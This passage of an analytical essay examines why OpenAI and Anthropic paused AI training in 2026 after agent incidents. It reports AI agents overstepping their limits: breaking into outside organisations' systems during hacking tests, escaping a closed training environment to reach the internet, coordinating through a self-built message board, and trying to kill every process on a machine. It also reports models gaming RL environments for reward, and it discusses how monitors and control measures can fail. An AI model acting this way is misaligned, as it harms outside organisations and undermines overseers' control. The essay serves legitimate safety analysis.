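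The comparison is imperfect because it covers only two companies, almost every fact about the pauses comes from them, and other things changed in the same weeks. In August, for example, OpenAI decided that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking.

### The incidents

- In June, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed this in September.
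- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests, beginning in April.
- On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and sent questions to a public chatbot.

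The full extent of the incidents took months to emerge. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents that hacked Hugging Face also hacked four other services. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, dating from January.

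### What OpenAI stopped

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon let them run code again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the other jobs one by one to decide which could restart. This account comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

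On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It began applying stricter controls to its own tests, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 18 August it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post, *Path to Astra*. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and safety research moved first. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini.

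OpenAI says the new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. The monitoring is much more expensive because it is ongoing. AI systems now monitor the company's advanced models whenever those models use tools in RL training or tests, and OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI won't bill its customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

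The incident of 20 September led to a second pause. The monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and a person cancelled it about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. OpenAI then paused training of all its most advanced models. Training restarted on 1 October, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), though OpenAI won't resume training the model that got out. The August and September pauses together stopped some of its most advanced training for about 25 days, or 7% of a year.

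OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back. Withholding the model may have cost more than either training pause, since a developer earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. But customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI didn't lose all of those sales.

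### What Anthropic stopped

In April, before the public knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff were producing new environments faster than the company could check them, and some of these let models earn rewards by cheating. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

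During the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and it put each affected environment back into use only after fixing it. Since the freeze applied to changes, some training may have continued on environments that had no known problems.

The same month, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet fixed conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year, a made-up figure for illustration, three months of this would cost about $19 million, plus whatever Anthropic lost by delaying the features.

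Anthropic stopped work again in July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It saw signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious one, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

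Tests inside Anthropic restarted fairly soon, and outside testing companies resumed work under stricter rules. Anthropic also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, but only for unreleased models. By 31 August most RL training was running again, though some environments still needed a person to check them or a better monitor.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed a faulty setup, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe the real systems were simulated. In September, after more tests, it concluded that the models had also been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5, the most worrying case, usually continued even when researchers edited the record to make that clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A company's first account of an accident can therefore be a poor guide to its cause, even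 when the company seems to be trying to be open.

In October Anthropic disclosed more unwanted actions on outside websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic said these cases had little real effect, but it restricted some kinds of internet access for models in testing, according to DT Next's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*.

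### Inquiries, a hearing and a lawsuit

Most of the official pressure came after the companies had already stopped work.

| Date in 2026 | What the developers did | Public pressure over agents at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments | No public incident |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI withdrew staff access to a long-running model, then restored some of it | No official action |
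| Late July | OpenAI halted tool-using research; Anthropic stopped its hacking tests | News of the Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI announced its RL pause; Anthropic held back riskier RL | Members of Congress promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused its most advanced training | A Senate probe had begun |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed that training | The Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an inquiry the day before |

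The Kill Switch bill was under discussion by 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Axios reported that in the second week of September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The New York Post, which broke the story, described the inquiry as months old, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that on 14 October the FTC sent the two companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The agency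 also reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives.

A hearing took place in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has apologised for the access to Australian government sites and admitted that the company responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. Such a suit protects a company's customers, but the agents mostly harmed organisations that weren't customers. None of those organisations appears to have sued, and no regulator appears to have fined either developer over the break-ins.

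The FTC's inquiry could have influenced the August and September pauses only if the companies knew about it before the public did. That is quite possible, because investigators often contact a company before announcing anything. But OpenAI resumed its most advanced training the day after the FTC confirmed the inquiry, so official attention evidently didn't prolong the pause.

### Why did the companies stop?

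By 4 July, OpenAI's agents had caused an outage on one of its own servers. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the system and resumed the hacking tests. About a week later the agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI halted tool-using work across its research clusters. The broader halt after the Hugging Face breach is consistent with a fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

But a server outage is less serious than an attack on another company. OpenAI also knew less in early July. Forlini reports that the company did not seem to know that its agents were cooperating through a message board they had built. OpenAI might have stopped earlier if it had understood what they were doing.

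Fear of damages alone probably doesn't explain the pauses. If each of the 100 organisations claimed $5 million from OpenAI, the total would be $500 million, about three days' revenue for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A regulator could do more harm, because FTC settlements often restrict a company's conduct for twenty years. A second accident would also be harder to defend in court, because OpenAI could no longer call such an accident unforeseeable.

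Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by fear of lawsuits. Two of its three victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, which gave them the information they needed to sue. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Silence would have been cheaper if the secret had held, but it would have been a large gamble because an outside testing company was involved and OpenAI's disclosure had given journalists a reason to ask.

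Both companies also had a reputation to protect before selling shares to the public. Anthropic revealed its April freeze on 31 August, eight weeks before it filed its prospectus, and the story made it look careful. But it can't have ordered the freeze to impress investors, because it kept quiet about it for four months. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was still saying in mid-August that it didn't need to slow down, although some of its RL environments were probably on hold then.

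The freeze also came before any public incident, so existing bad publicity can't have caused it, though Anthropic may have feared future publicity. OpenAI also withdrew staff access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions inside the company, and restored limited access after adding controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, describes that pause. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the model once issued a command to shut down every process it could on the computer it was using, but the command timed out.

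Anthropic did much of its security work in April to protect its own property. The company thought that Mythos would attract well-funded attackers and that its own agents were becoming too numerous for its existing controls. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Protecting its property doesn't explain why it stopped the hacking tests in July. Those tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so stopping them mainly protected outsiders.

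Concern about safety fits more of the cases. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating for rewards, although no outsider had been hurt and no journalist was asking about it. The company later tested how much such cheating matters by training a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems, more so than Anthropic's public models. The experiment gives Anthropic a good safety reason for the freeze, though the company designed the experiment and judged the results itself. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, because a model that learns to cheat on its practice tasks will be less useful to customers.

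OpenAI denies that its August safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Forlini notes that its safety rules had already committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI therefore made that promise before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, describing "real concern" among researchers who had found that the problem was wider than they first thought. Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand.

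The September pause is the hardest to explain by liability. A few questions to a public chatbot did almost no harm, yet OpenAI stopped training all its most advanced models. Its staff may have worried about what a more dangerous model could do with the gap that let the questions through, or about more bad publicity while a senator was investigating. The gap might also have exposed company secrets.

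Internal concerns were enough to make both companies stop some work, but not to make Anthropic check its hacking tests properly. The company admits that its April effort missed these tests, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection. It began its search only after OpenAI's accident became public, when the break-ins had already gone unnoticed for months. Publicity about that accident therefore seems to have led Anthropic to examine the tests in which its agents were most likely to harm outsiders.

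### Did the agents lose any autonomy?

The clearest loss is live internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company now trains its most advanced models offline, using a stored copy of part of the web. The models still have browsers, coding tools and software for operating a computer, but can communicate only with approved agents. According to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026), OpenAI will keep this rule until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". The company hasn't said which improvements would be enough.

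Like Replit, OpenAI removed the permission that had caused trouble and left the agents free to do almost everything else. It also now has teams of its best hacking models searching copies of its research systems for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still had a connection to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and that this will include defending against other models. But it lets outsiders check some of this work, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities in October.

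Neither company now requires a person to approve each action. AI monitors watch the agents, and people step in when an alarm goes off. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the work if they can't. For the dental firm, this would be the third setting with a good alarm added. The monitoring is expensive, which suggests how much OpenAI values letting agents act without approval. It could have saved the computing by requiring human approval instead, but presumably expected the waiting to cost more.

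The monitors can fail in ways that matter if a model has hidden goals. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the break-ins. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Some human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

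OpenAI's offline rule covers training and most tests, but not the models that employees use for practical work, which probably includes much AI research. Those models have broader access. OpenAI monitors them whenever they use tools, and relies more on their good behaviour. A company can also loosen such controls quickly. OpenAI made its first controls on the long-running model deliberately strict, then adjusted them within weeks to interrupt the model less often.

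The pauses directly slowed some research, because a model can't run experiments while its cluster is closed. But the companies used the time to prepare to restart. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it had paused some training to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Over roughly the same months, Claude came to lead a much larger share of Anthropic's research. The pauses didn't reverse the growth in delegation, though it might have been faster without them.

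People now have more say over when a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before customers can. It also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. These requirements are a better response to something like Agent-4 than an offline training environment, because a model with bad goals could do a lot of harm without reaching the internet. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it is willing to delay a valuable product for safety reasons. Neither company has announced a comparable limit on how much research its agents may lead.
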